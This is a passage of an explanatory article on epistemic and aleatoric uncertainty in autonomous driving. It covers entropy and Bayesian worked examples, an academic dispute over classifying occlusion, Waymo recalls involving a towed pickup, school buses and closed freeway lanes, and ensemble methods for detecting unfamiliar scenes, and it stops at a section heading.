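# Sources of epistemic uncertainty in autonomous driving: limited training data, occlusion and unknown driver traits

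## What a self-driving car can fail to know

The software that drives a self-driving car has to act on incomplete knowledge of the road. Researchers sort the resulting uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better view could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains after the software has learned everything available to it, such as chance variation in what a driver does.

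A self-driving car can lack knowledge in three main ways. Its models may have had too few examples of a scene to learn from. A parked vehicle or a building may block the sensors' view of part of the road, which engineers call occlusion. Driver traits, which are lasting properties such as aggressiveness, shape how other drivers behave, but no sensor can measure them directly. Self-driving cars operate on public roads despite these gaps, and Waymo gives its total mileage in the title of *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

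### From sensors to steering

Most driving software works in stages, and Hu (2022) described their usual order in *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis. Sensors first collect data about the surroundings. Cameras supply the finest detail, radar measures distance and speed, and lidar builds a three-dimensional cloud of points by timing the return of light beams. Perception software turns these readings into a description of the scene, with the road, the traffic lights and the position of each vehicle and pedestrian. It also locates the self-driving car, called the ego vehicle, on a detailed map. Prediction software then forecasts the positions of other road users over the next few seconds, a task known as trajectory prediction. The planner chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed, and a control module converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands.

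*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a planner can use uncertain predictions. For each nearby road user, the predictor takes in recent positions, speeds and accelerations together with the local map, and returns a probability distribution over future trajectories. The planner first uses constraints on vehicle dynamics and safety to rule out clearly unsuitable paths. It then looks for the path that minimizes an objective function, which includes a risk term computed from the distribution.

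The predictor returns a distribution because the same past motion can lead to several futures. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car approaching an intersection in a lane marked for going straight or turning left. Its path so far fits either manoeuvre. If the predictor gave the planner only the likelier manoeuvre, the planner could choose a path that would lead to a collision if the car made the other one.

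Errors pass through the same sequence, from perception to prediction to planning. If perception misses a cyclist, prediction doesn't forecast the cyclist's movement, and the planner treats the occupied space as free road. McAllister, Gal and colleagues concluded in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that engineers must judge each component's errors by their final effect on the driving. Hu made the related point that errors cascade when a module passes on its best guess without the associated uncertainty.

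End-to-end systems merge the stages into a single neural network that goes from sensor input to a planned path. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training on recorded driving. When Hu wrote in 2022, the vast majority of companies used separate modules. Hu preferred the end-to-end design, arguing that engineers cannot list every driving situation and write a rule for it. Much of the industry has since moved that way. Tesla scrapped its older code for an end-to-end architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, and Waymo's researchers built EMMA, a research model that maps camera data directly to planned trajectories. But in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software,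 Srikanth Thirumalai, warned that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks, since even the largest models still hallucinate. NVIDIA runs both designs side by side. Nikkei Business's sponsored *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit* report (2026) describes a classical stack and a reasoning stack that each propose a trajectory, and an arbitration layer that chooses between them in real time.

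A parked van can hide a pedestrian from the cameras of both a modular car and one driven by a single network, but the two designs differ in what an engineer can inspect afterwards. A modular car keeps a list of detected objects, so an engineer can see that the pedestrian is missing from it. A single network may not produce such a list unless it is designed to, as EMMA is.

### Chance and ignorance

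Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the distinction with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds on whether the coin will land heads or tails and on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but only the question about the word can be settled by looking up the answer in a dictionary.

Shao and colleagues note that a vehicle's control commands have a limited randomness from moment to moment, so its exact position a second from now stays slightly uncertain however well a model has learned the driver's habits. This uncertainty is called aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty arises when, for example, a predictor trained only on slow city streets is used at a fast rural junction. The scene is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the predictor's training data, and the forecast may be badly wrong in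 a way that training on recordings from similar junctions would have corrected.

A single probability cannot show whether uncertainty comes from chance or from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a completely unknown coin, for which every bias from always-tails to always-heads is equally plausible. Heads has a probability of one half in both cases, because the unknown coin's possible biases average to one half. Similarly, a predictor may give a left turn a 50 percent chance whether its training data include ten thousand drivers who split evenly at that junction or none at all.

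Information theory offers a way to pull the two apart. Write Y for the outcome and J for whatever is unknown but fixed, here the coin's bias. Then

total uncertainty = average uncertainty about Y once J is known + information that J carries about Y

or, in symbols, H(Y) = E[H(Y | J)] + I(J; Y). H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair toss has one bit. The term E[H(Y | J)] is the aleatoric part, because it survives even when someone reveals J. The term I(J; Y), the mutual information, is the epistemic part. For the coin known to be fair, the whole bit is aleatoric. For a coin that is certainly either two-headed or two-tailed, the whole bit is epistemic, and one toss removes it. The coin of unknown bias falls between them, with about 0.72 bits of chance and 0.28 bits of ignorance. In practice engineers often estimate the epistemic part with an ensemble, several models trained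 for the same task, and read disagreement among them as its sign.

### Weights, hidden road and other drivers

In a driving system, at least three different things can play the part of J.

When training data is limited, many settings of the model's weights fit the examples about equally well, but they can give quite different answers for a scene unlike any of those examples. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with an idealised learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the data so far. Each new example can only rule hypotheses out, so the set shrinks, and so does the range of answers the learner must still allow. More training examples therefore reduce this uncertainty, provided they resemble the scene in question. But recording and labelling new scenes and retraining the model take time, so they can't help a car already at the junction.

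Occlusion leaves the current state of the road unknown. Even with an excellent model and an ordinary scene, the sensors cannot detect what is behind a parked van. The car can often reduce this uncertainty within seconds by driving on to get a better view. *Navigation under uncertainty* (2024) shows this process in recorded traffic scenes. Its model starts by allowing for up to two pedestrians in every hidden region and represents each by a bell-shaped distribution over positions. If no pedestrian comes into view near a region, the model keeps only the positions that were hidden a moment ago and are still hidden. As the ego vehicle passed a row of parked vehicles, some of the distributions shrank and others disappeared. Where a real pedestrian emerged, a distribution tightened around the true position. These were a few selected scenes, so they illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence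 of how reliably it works.

A self-driving car may not know another driver's traits, such as how readily that driver gives way, which a model of merging traffic might represent as a parameter. Even if the model has the right form and every car is visible, the parameter's value for a particular driver can still be unknown. Watching the driver reduces this uncertainty, but how quickly depends on what the driver does. A driver cruising alone on an open road reveals little about whether they would let another car in.

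Collecting more of the wrong data can leave such a gap unchanged. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved this with a small construction. A hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training examples come from one place, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to J, but the model must predict the label at another place, where it equals J. No matter how many examples the model gets from the first place, its uncertainty about the answer stays at one full bit. All of that uncertainty is epistemic on the mutual-information measure, since anyone who knew J would have none, and a single observation at the second place removes it. In driving, J could be whether someone is standing behind a particular van right now. Recordings from other streets and other days can teach a model how often people stand behind vans, but not whether someone is behind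 this one, which a single look past the bumper would show.

Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a sample-reducible part, which more of the same data removes, and a mechanism-reducible part, which requires data from a different source. The distinction matters in practice for rare scenes, because if only a fraction η of the training examples is informative, n examples barely help unless η is at least roughly 1/n. If a scene turns up once in ten million recordings, ordinary driving starts to help only after about ten million recordings. Engineers who stage the scene or search for it can do much better.

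### Belief, Bayes' rule and the decision to look

The probabilities that the ego vehicle assigns to things it cannot observe make up its belief. Bayes' rule governs how a belief should change when evidence arrives:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

This example uses invented figures for the van described earlier. Based on experience of similar streets, the chance that a pedestrian is behind it is 10 percent. As the car approaches, its sensors get a brief view of the ground beneath the van. The software detects feet 80 percent of the time if someone is behind the van, and mistakenly reports them 5 percent of the time if nobody is.

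The probability that a pedestrian is present but undetected is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, and the probability that the space is empty and the software raises no false alarm is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. If the software detects nothing, the probability of a pedestrian therefore falls from 10 percent to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.855), or about 2.3 percent. If the software reports feet, the probability rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64 percent. The car is then less certain than it was before, because 64 percent is closer to even odds than 10 percent is. Evidence reduces uncertainty on average, but a single observation can increase it.

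The same arithmetic works for a driver trait. The hypothesis changes from "a pedestrian is there" to "this driver tends to yield", and the evidence changes from a glimpse of feet to seeing the driver ease off the accelerator.

The 10, 80 and 5 percent have to be estimated from data, so limited data also affects the other two problems. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind a BMW system that drives itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one worked example, three sensors face 1,000 representative pedestrian encounters and miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Estimating a miss rate of zero for the best sensor would be too optimistic, because a sensor that misses once in 5,000 encounters would usually get through 1,000 without a miss. Averaging over all the miss rates that fit the record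 gives miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. (If every rate is equally plausible at the start, Bayes' rule adds one to the misses and two to the encounters.) If the car brakes whenever at least two of the three sensors detect someone, the probability of missing a pedestrian falls to about 1.1 in 100,000.

That last figure assumes that the sensors fail independently, which Werling and colleagues justify by noting that camera, lidar and radar work on different physical principles. The assumption is reasonable for glare or electronic faults, but a parked van blocks the camera and the lidar together, and the real figure could then be far worse.

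A belief only matters if it changes what the car does. The standard mathematical description of that link is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. It has these ingredients:

- a set of possible states s, for example pedestrian present or absent, along with the positions and speeds of everyone involved;
- a set of actions a, such as keeping speed, slowing or edging sideways for a better view;
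- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a turns state s into state s′;
- observation probabilities O(o | s′, a), which give the chance of the sensor reading o in the new state;
- a reward or cost for each state and action, usually with a discount on later ones.

After each action and observation, the belief b changes by Bayes' rule, with an extra step for the time that has passed:

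b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum moves the old belief forward in time to account for changes such as a hidden pedestrian taking a step. The factor O then reweights each state by how likely the new reading would be in that state, and ∝ means that the results still need scaling to add up to one. A solution to the POMDP is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every belief and minimises expected cost over time. Computing an exact solution is infeasible for realistic traffic, so working planners approximate one.

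The formalism is useful because it assigns a value to looking. In the van example, suppose that passing at full speed carries a penalty of 200 if a pedestrian is there and 0 if not, while slowing down carries a penalty of 8 for lost time and prevents any harm. These numbers are again invented. At a belief of 10 percent, passing at speed has an expected penalty of 20, so a car that must decide at once should slow down. If the car can wait for the glimpse under the van, at a penalty of 1, there is a probability of 0.125 that the software reports feet and the car slows. With probability 0.875 it reports nothing, and the car can pass at an expected penalty of about 4.6. The total expected penalty is 1 + 0.125 × 8 + 0.875 × 4.6, or roughly 6. This is lower than for either immediate choice, so the car looks first without needing a rule that tells it to.

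Most of that 6 is residual danger to a pedestrian whom the sensors missed. The people who set the penalties must judge whether a penalty of 200 can represent that danger, because mathematics can't settle the question. Some engineers avoid probabilities here and have the car guard against a reachable set, which contains every position a road user could occupy at a given time under stated limits on speed and acceleration. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a set of possibilities is arguably better suited to expressing ignorance than a probability distribution, because a distribution must always spread a total probability of one over the alternatives.

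### A dispute over one pedestrian

Researchers agree fairly well on the two definitions and then apply them to the same pedestrian with opposite results.

Hu classed occlusion as epistemic because a pedestrian either is or is not behind the vehicle blocking the view, and the car doesn't know which. Hu treated a stop sign lost in glare the same way. Yet the blog post *bayesian deep learning for safe ai* uses occlusions and over-exposed parts of an image as its examples of aleatoric uncertainty. The post follows a division in which more training data explains away epistemic uncertainty and greater sensor precision explains away aleatoric uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017) proposed this division in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, and it became standard in computer vision. Hu's acknowledgements thank Kendall for guidance on research, so each very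 likely knew how the other used the terms.

Papers also disagree about whether uncertainty over where a person intends to go is epistemic or aleatoric. In *Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach* (2024), a paper from Delft University of Technology, Li, Li and colleagues classify the unobserved causes of a driver's decisions as aleatoric. Drivers do not share all the information needed to predict them, and sensors miss some of what drivers respond to. Drone footage, for instance, may not show turn signals. Li and colleagues call this uncertainty irreducible "regardless of the size of the data set" and reserve the word epistemic for rare situations. Shao and colleagues also classify a driver's choice between turning left and going straight as aleatoric. *From Goals, Waypoints & Paths To Long Term Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2020) instead treats a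 pedestrian's unknown destination as epistemic and only the choice of route to it as aleatoric.

Li and colleagues disagree with Hu very little about the facts. They also write that once a model gets close to the aleatoric limit, "the types of data must be diversified", so they concede that a sensor able to detect turn signals would lower the uncertainty they call irreducible. They ask what more data of the same type could do, while Hu lets the car's information change and asks whether there is a fact to find out.

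The pedestrian behind the van illustrates this. Suppose a company has 10,000 recordings of cars approaching vans like this one, and in 1,000 of them someone was standing behind the van. If the camera image is fixed and the company can only add more recordings of the same kind, the best possible model will estimate a probability of about 10 percent, even after a million more recordings, so the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If the camera can move two metres to the left, the car can see whether someone is there, and the same uncertainty counts as epistemic. With only five recordings instead of 10,000, it would also be uncertain whether 10 percent is the right figure, and everyone in the dispute would call that uncertainty epistemic.

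Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is meaningful only relative to a setting, which includes the model's inputs and the hypotheses it can express. Adding an input can separate cases that used to overlap, which lowers aleatoric uncertainty, but it also makes the model harder to fit, which raises epistemic uncertainty until more data arrives. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, also accepts that measuring additional features can reduce what had counted as aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a sensor that sees under vehicles would help detect the pedestrian hidden by the van, but the model would need many recordings of the undersides of vans to learn from.

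Long before machine learning took up the terms, the structural engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) argued in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that the label depends on the modeller. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, and aleatory if not. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* extends the argument to systems that can gather information as they go. A chatbot that can ask follow-up questions faces reducible uncertainty until it stops asking, when whatever uncertainty remains becomes irreducible. A car approaching a van is in much the same position, but its braking distance limits how long it can keep gathering information. The post also reports that Mucsányi and colleagues compared twelve estimation methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the supposed aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which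 is a concern for anyone hoping to measure the two separately.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters when a car can still learn more before it acts. It isn't needed to estimate total risk. Werling and colleagues call it "not crucial" because probability theory can carry both kinds through to a risk estimate, and Hu also went on to model both with probability distributions without separating them. But a total doesn't show which uncertainty the car could reduce. Werling and colleagues class the unpredictable appearance of a pedestrian in the lane as aleatoric, because collecting more data will not make a pedestrian's appearance less likely. That is true, but the car needs to find out whether a pedestrian is there, and it can slow down or change its angle to do so. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant when a decision is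 forced, but add that many decisions can wait or can include steps to learn more. Many driving decisions are of this kind until the last second or so.

From here on, epistemic uncertainty means any uncertainty that more data or a better view could reduce, including uncertainty about a hidden pedestrian or an unknown driver trait, even where a source such as Li and colleagues calls it aleatoric. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains. For example, even with a pedestrian in full view and a model trained on years of recordings, nobody can be quite sure whether the pedestrian's next step will be off the curb.

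## Rare road scenes: a towed pickup and stopped school buses

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, Arizona, a tow truck was driving straight ahead in a center turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. Part of the pickup stuck out into the travel lane on the right, where a driverless Waymo car came up from behind and hit it with its front left side. The tow truck didn't stop. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, which was still partly in more than one lane.

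These details come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that oversees vehicle recalls. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Neither car was carrying riders, according to a statement by Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix*.

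Waymo traced the collisions to trajectory prediction. When a tow truck pulls a pickup backwards, the pickup's front wheels, which steer it, are at the rear. If they are turned to one side, the pickup keeps moving at an angle to the tow truck. Waymo told NHTSA that its software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of a vehicle in this position, and Peña blamed the "persistent orientation mismatch" between pickup and tow truck. Neither account gives the predicted path. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line, as a trailer does after a turn, and clear the lane, though this is a guess.

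### Why the second car made the same mistake

The second collision is typical of an error caused by missing knowledge. Suppose a fleet's software mispredicts 1 percent of the unusual vehicles its cars encounter. If momentary sensor noise causes the mistakes, two cars that encounter the same vehicle each have an independent 1 percent chance of error, and both go wrong in 1 of every 10,000 such pairs of encounters. But if the software gets the same 1 percent of vehicles wrong every time, because nothing in its training showed how they move, both cars go wrong in 1 of every 100 pairs. Real errors fall somewhere in between, since two cars never approach at exactly the same angle and speed.

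Cars on the same software release run the same trained models, so the second car had no experience that the first one lacked. A human driver who came along a few minutes later might have followed a tow truck like this before. An advantage of shared software is that one repair can be applied to every car. Waymo updated all 444 affected cars between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

However, repetition only shows that the two cars shared a cause. A badly chosen rule would produce the same error across a fleet just as reliably as a gap in the training data would. The public record doesn't settle which it was, because Waymo entered "NR" (not reported) in the field for the cause.

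A lack of training data is a reasonable guess at the cause. Waymo called such combinations of vehicles exceptionally rare, so its training recordings probably held few examples or none. But the predictor's design could also be responsible. Some predictors are designed on the assumption that a vehicle travels roughly in the direction its body points, and such a model would mispredict a pickup towed at an angle even after thousands of examples. The first cars received new software nine days after the collisions, far too soon for ordinary driving to have supplied many more examples, so Waymo's engineers almost certainly changed the software directly or trained it on examples they had searched for, staged or simulated.

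### School buses with their stop arms out

Waymo's trouble with school buses has lasted much longer. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an early case. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street towards the right side of a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

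Waymo filed a recall on 10 December and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its driving software included features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The fault began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the path while the bus still had its stop arm out.

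Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. Between 5 and 17 November they installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took precedence over staying stopped for a bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and of no collisions.

In this explanation, an older rule and a new prediction method, each with a sensible purpose, produced a bad result together, and a shortage of training examples played no part. The engineers released the new method without realising how it would interact with the rule. A test with enough stopped school buses might have revealed this.

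A week after Waymo completed the fix, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, sent the company an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses and had asked the company not to operate when students travel. In one case, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo refused to suspend service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its software fixes were sufficient.

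The incidents continued, and Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* describes a further case on 25 March. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix.

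Most of the incidents came after the fix, but over a much longer period, so there may have been fewer per school day. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months when Waymo replaced it, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year later. Austin's figures suggest a decline, with 19 cases in the first months of the school year and five more by mid-January, although the winter holidays fell in between. Outsiders can't calculate the rate for the whole fleet because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. But the fix was supposed to end the behaviour, and the later incidents suggest that it was incomplete or that some of them had another cause.

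### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of the later incidents had another immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account of it. On the morning of 12 January 2026, in clear weather, an empty Waymo car was driving towards an Austin school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people advise the cars from a distance. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other passenger vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

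A wrong answer from a trusted source can overturn a correct estimate. Suppose the software puts the probability of an active school bus at 95 percent, and the agents answer correctly 99 percent of the time. If an agent wrongly answers "No", Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or about 16 percent, and the software now treats an active bus as unlikely. The calculation is sound as long as the 99 percent figure is accurate. If agents are less reliable when the bus is far away or the video is poor, the software gives their answers too much weight in those cases.

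Perception may have contributed as well. The NTSB account doesn't explain why the software requested a human check. The software may have had difficulty detecting the lights from across a wide road, a problem that more recordings from that angle might have reduced, or Waymo may have required a check at every school bus. The investigators had not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

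Limited training data may therefore have caused the school-bus incidents, but the public records don't establish this, and it seems less likely here than in Phoenix. School buses stop on ordinary streets every school morning, and a fleet that drives two million miles a week must pass many of them. The records support two more specific explanations: the conflict between the rule and the new predictions in autumn 2025, and the agent's mistake in January. NHTSA hasn't yet determined what caused the other incidents.

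### Closed freeway lanes

In 2026 the pattern seen with the towed pickup, many cars making one mistake within a short time, appeared again at freeway construction sites. Waymo decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles and described the events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In five events in Phoenix on 19 April, Waymo cars drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

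Waymo said the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These are different problems. More examples could correct a failure to recognise cones and signs in an unfamiliar arrangement. Wrong priorities are a flaw in how the software weighs one danger against another, and can lead to a bad choice even when the car has recognised everything correctly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on a recall from the month before, shows wrong priorities without a recognition failure. On faster roads, a Waymo car could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down, but still not stop.

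The June remedy addressed both parts of the problem, and by 29 June every driverless car had it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways from 11 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited repeated entries into active construction zones, including a closure near Burlingame that three Waymo cars entered, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the country and filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on the remedy when Claims Journal published *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) on 23 November. The company reported no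 collisions or injuries from these events.

Construction crews can arrange cones, signs and vehicles in many ways, so a fix that handles the closures of April and May may not handle those of October. That would explain the new incidents, but so would a remaining error in the priorities, and Waymo has not published enough detail to distinguish between the two explanations.

### How slowly mileage closes a gap

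A company might hope to find such scenes simply by driving more. A statistical rule of thumb, the rule of three, gives an idea of how long that takes. Suppose that a scene turns up at random, at an average rate of λ times per mile. The probability that a fleet drives n miles without meeting it is

P(no sighting in n miles) = e^(−λn)

The highest rate consistent with no encounters, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 0.05. Then λn = ln 20, which is about 3, so λ is about 3/n. If a fleet has driven 100 million miles without meeting a pickup towed at an angle, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 100 million miles. A fleet that drives 500 million miles a year could then meet as many as about 15 a year, though the real number may be far lower.

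These distances are realistic. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and had an estimated 2,000 vehicles on the road when NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation that October. The fleet was driving two million miles a week, or about 1,000 per vehicle. At that rate, 10,000 vehicles would drive about 500 million miles in a year. Claims Journal carried reports in October 2026 that Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles.

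Halving the upper limit on a scene's frequency requires twice the mileage. To show at the same confidence that a scene occurs no more than once per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive 300 million miles without encountering it. The calculation also assumes that sightings are independent and that future roads resemble past ones, and both assumptions can fail. Rare scenes can arrive in clusters, as when two Waymo cars encountered the same pickup within minutes and one road closure produced seven entries in a day. A company that expands to freeways or to a snowy city can't rely much on the miles it drove on dry city streets.

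The variety of rare scenes makes the problem worse. If there were 1,000 kinds of rare scene, each occurring once per 100 million miles on average, a fleet would still not have met about 368 of them after 100 million miles, 135 after 200 million and 18 after 400 million. If there were instead 10,000 kinds, each ten times rarer, the fleet would meet a rare scene just as often, about once every 100,000 miles. But after 400 million miles it would still not have met about 6,700 kinds. At that point, about two out of three rare scenes it met would be new to it. Nobody knows how many kinds of scene occur on real roads or how rare each one is, so it is hard to say which case is closer to the truth.

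A model may not learn a rare scene from one recording. A single recording of a towed pickup sitting at an angle to its direction of travel is one example among millions of vehicles that travel in the direction they point, so ordinary training may hardly change the model's predictions. Engineers usually have to notice the recording and give it extra weight in training.

A fleet can have a good average safety record because it drives better than people in the scenes that make up nearly all of its mileage, yet still mishandle a few rare scenes. Waymo says that its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers.

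### Larger datasets and simulated scenes

Developers can reasonably reply to this arithmetic that their cars don't have to encounter every scene by chance. A model trained on enough varied driving may handle a new scene by combining what it learned from others, and engineers can collect or create scenes missing from the training data.

The best evidence for the first part comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), in which Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained models of different sizes on a dataset of 500,000 hours of driving. Performance improved as a power law of training compute, as it does for language models, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute cut the error by the same proportion. The best use of additional compute was to increase model size about 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. Performance also improved in closed-loop tests, in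 which the model's own driving changes what it meets next. These tests matter because a small error can put a real car in a position that its training data didn't cover.

A scaling law describes average performance, though, and ordinary driving makes up most of that average. If one scene in ten million contains a slanting pickup, a model can get every such scene wrong with almost no effect on its average error. A larger model may well do better on these scenes too, but only separate tests on them can show whether it does.

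In spring 2025, Waymo released WOD-E2E, a dataset of rare driving situations. It contains 4,021 segments, about 12 hours of driving, selected because such situations make up less than 0.03 percent of everyday driving. Collecting 12 hours of them therefore takes at least 40,000 hours of driving, which shows how much more efficient it is to search for rare scenes than to train on everything. But 0.03 percent is still about 1 in 3,300, and a scene that occurs once in 100 million miles is far rarer. A dataset of this size would probably not include it.

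Engineers can also simulate scenes that no car has recorded. In February 2026 Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, a generative simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces matching camera and lidar data for scenes that the company's cars would almost never encounter, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. With a tool like this, engineers could create thousands of variations on the Phoenix pickup scene, with different angles, speeds and lanes, to train and test the predictor.

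The method has two weak points. First, a person or an automatic search has to come up with the scene, and before December 2023 few people would have thought to ask for a pickup towed backwards with its wheels turned. Second, the simulator has to get the motion right. A generator trained mostly on normal towing might let the pickup straighten out behind the tow truck, and a predictor trained on its output would then learn the mistake that engineers wanted to remove. Checking for this error requires recordings of a real tow of this kind or a physical model of it.

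Simulation has not yet eliminated errors in rare road scenes. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in April, May, October and November 2026, after the company had presented its new simulator. These incidents don't show that simulation is ineffective, because the public doesn't hear about the errors it prevents, and Waymo hasn't disclosed whether it had simulated closures like these.

The June recall also relied on information that neither recordings nor simulators can supply. Waymo told NHTSA that, besides the new software, it had made operational changes to identify construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. As with the pedestrian behind the van, recordings from elsewhere can't show whether a certain ramp in Phoenix will be closed tonight, but Waymo can find out from a highway department notice before the car sets off.

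Another part of the remedy slows the car when the software detects that it may be in a construction zone. The car can take this precaution without being certain and before anyone has collected more examples, but only if the software detects something unusual about the road.

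## Testing whether trajectory predictors recognise unfamiliar scenes

A trajectory predictor returns a forecast for every scene, even one unlike anything in its training data. The planner can slow down there only if it gets a sign that the forecast is unreliable. Checks on the camera and lidar data can miss the problem, because the car may detect a vehicle correctly and still predict the wrong path for it, as Waymo's account of the towed pickup suggests. Guo and Su (2025) therefore argue in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* that engineers should detect out-of-distribution scenes at the prediction stage, since planners act on predicted futures.

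### Several models from the same recordings

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same recordings. One network might in effect learn that a vehicle will keep moving in its recent direction of travel, and another that it will move in the direction its body points. Nearly all vehicles travel the way they point, so the two networks make almost the same forecasts in ordinary traffic, and the recordings give no reason to prefer either. Their forecasts differ only for something like a pickup being towed at an angle.

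Ideally a forecast would average over every possible setting of the network's weights, giving more influence to settings the recordings support better. Nobody can compute this for a large network, so engineers use an ensemble as a small sample of the possible settings. They train the same network several times, randomly varying the starting weights and the order of the examples, and each run ends with different weights. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, built five-member ensembles this way from recordings of intersections. At one intersection in Tianjin, China, the single networks had average errors of 0.40 to 0.41 metres over three seconds, and averaging their forecasts reduced the error to 0.39 metres.

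Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. The software makes several forecasts, switching off a different random selection of the network's units each time, so the forecasts vary, somewhat like those of an ensemble. In the Tianjin test, dropout increased the error to 0.48 metres, possibly because the method also required a change to the training objective. Both methods multiply the computation for each forecast, and an ensemble also uses more memory. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) gives this as a reason ensembles are difficult to run on vehicles with limited computing power.

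### Disagreement in bits

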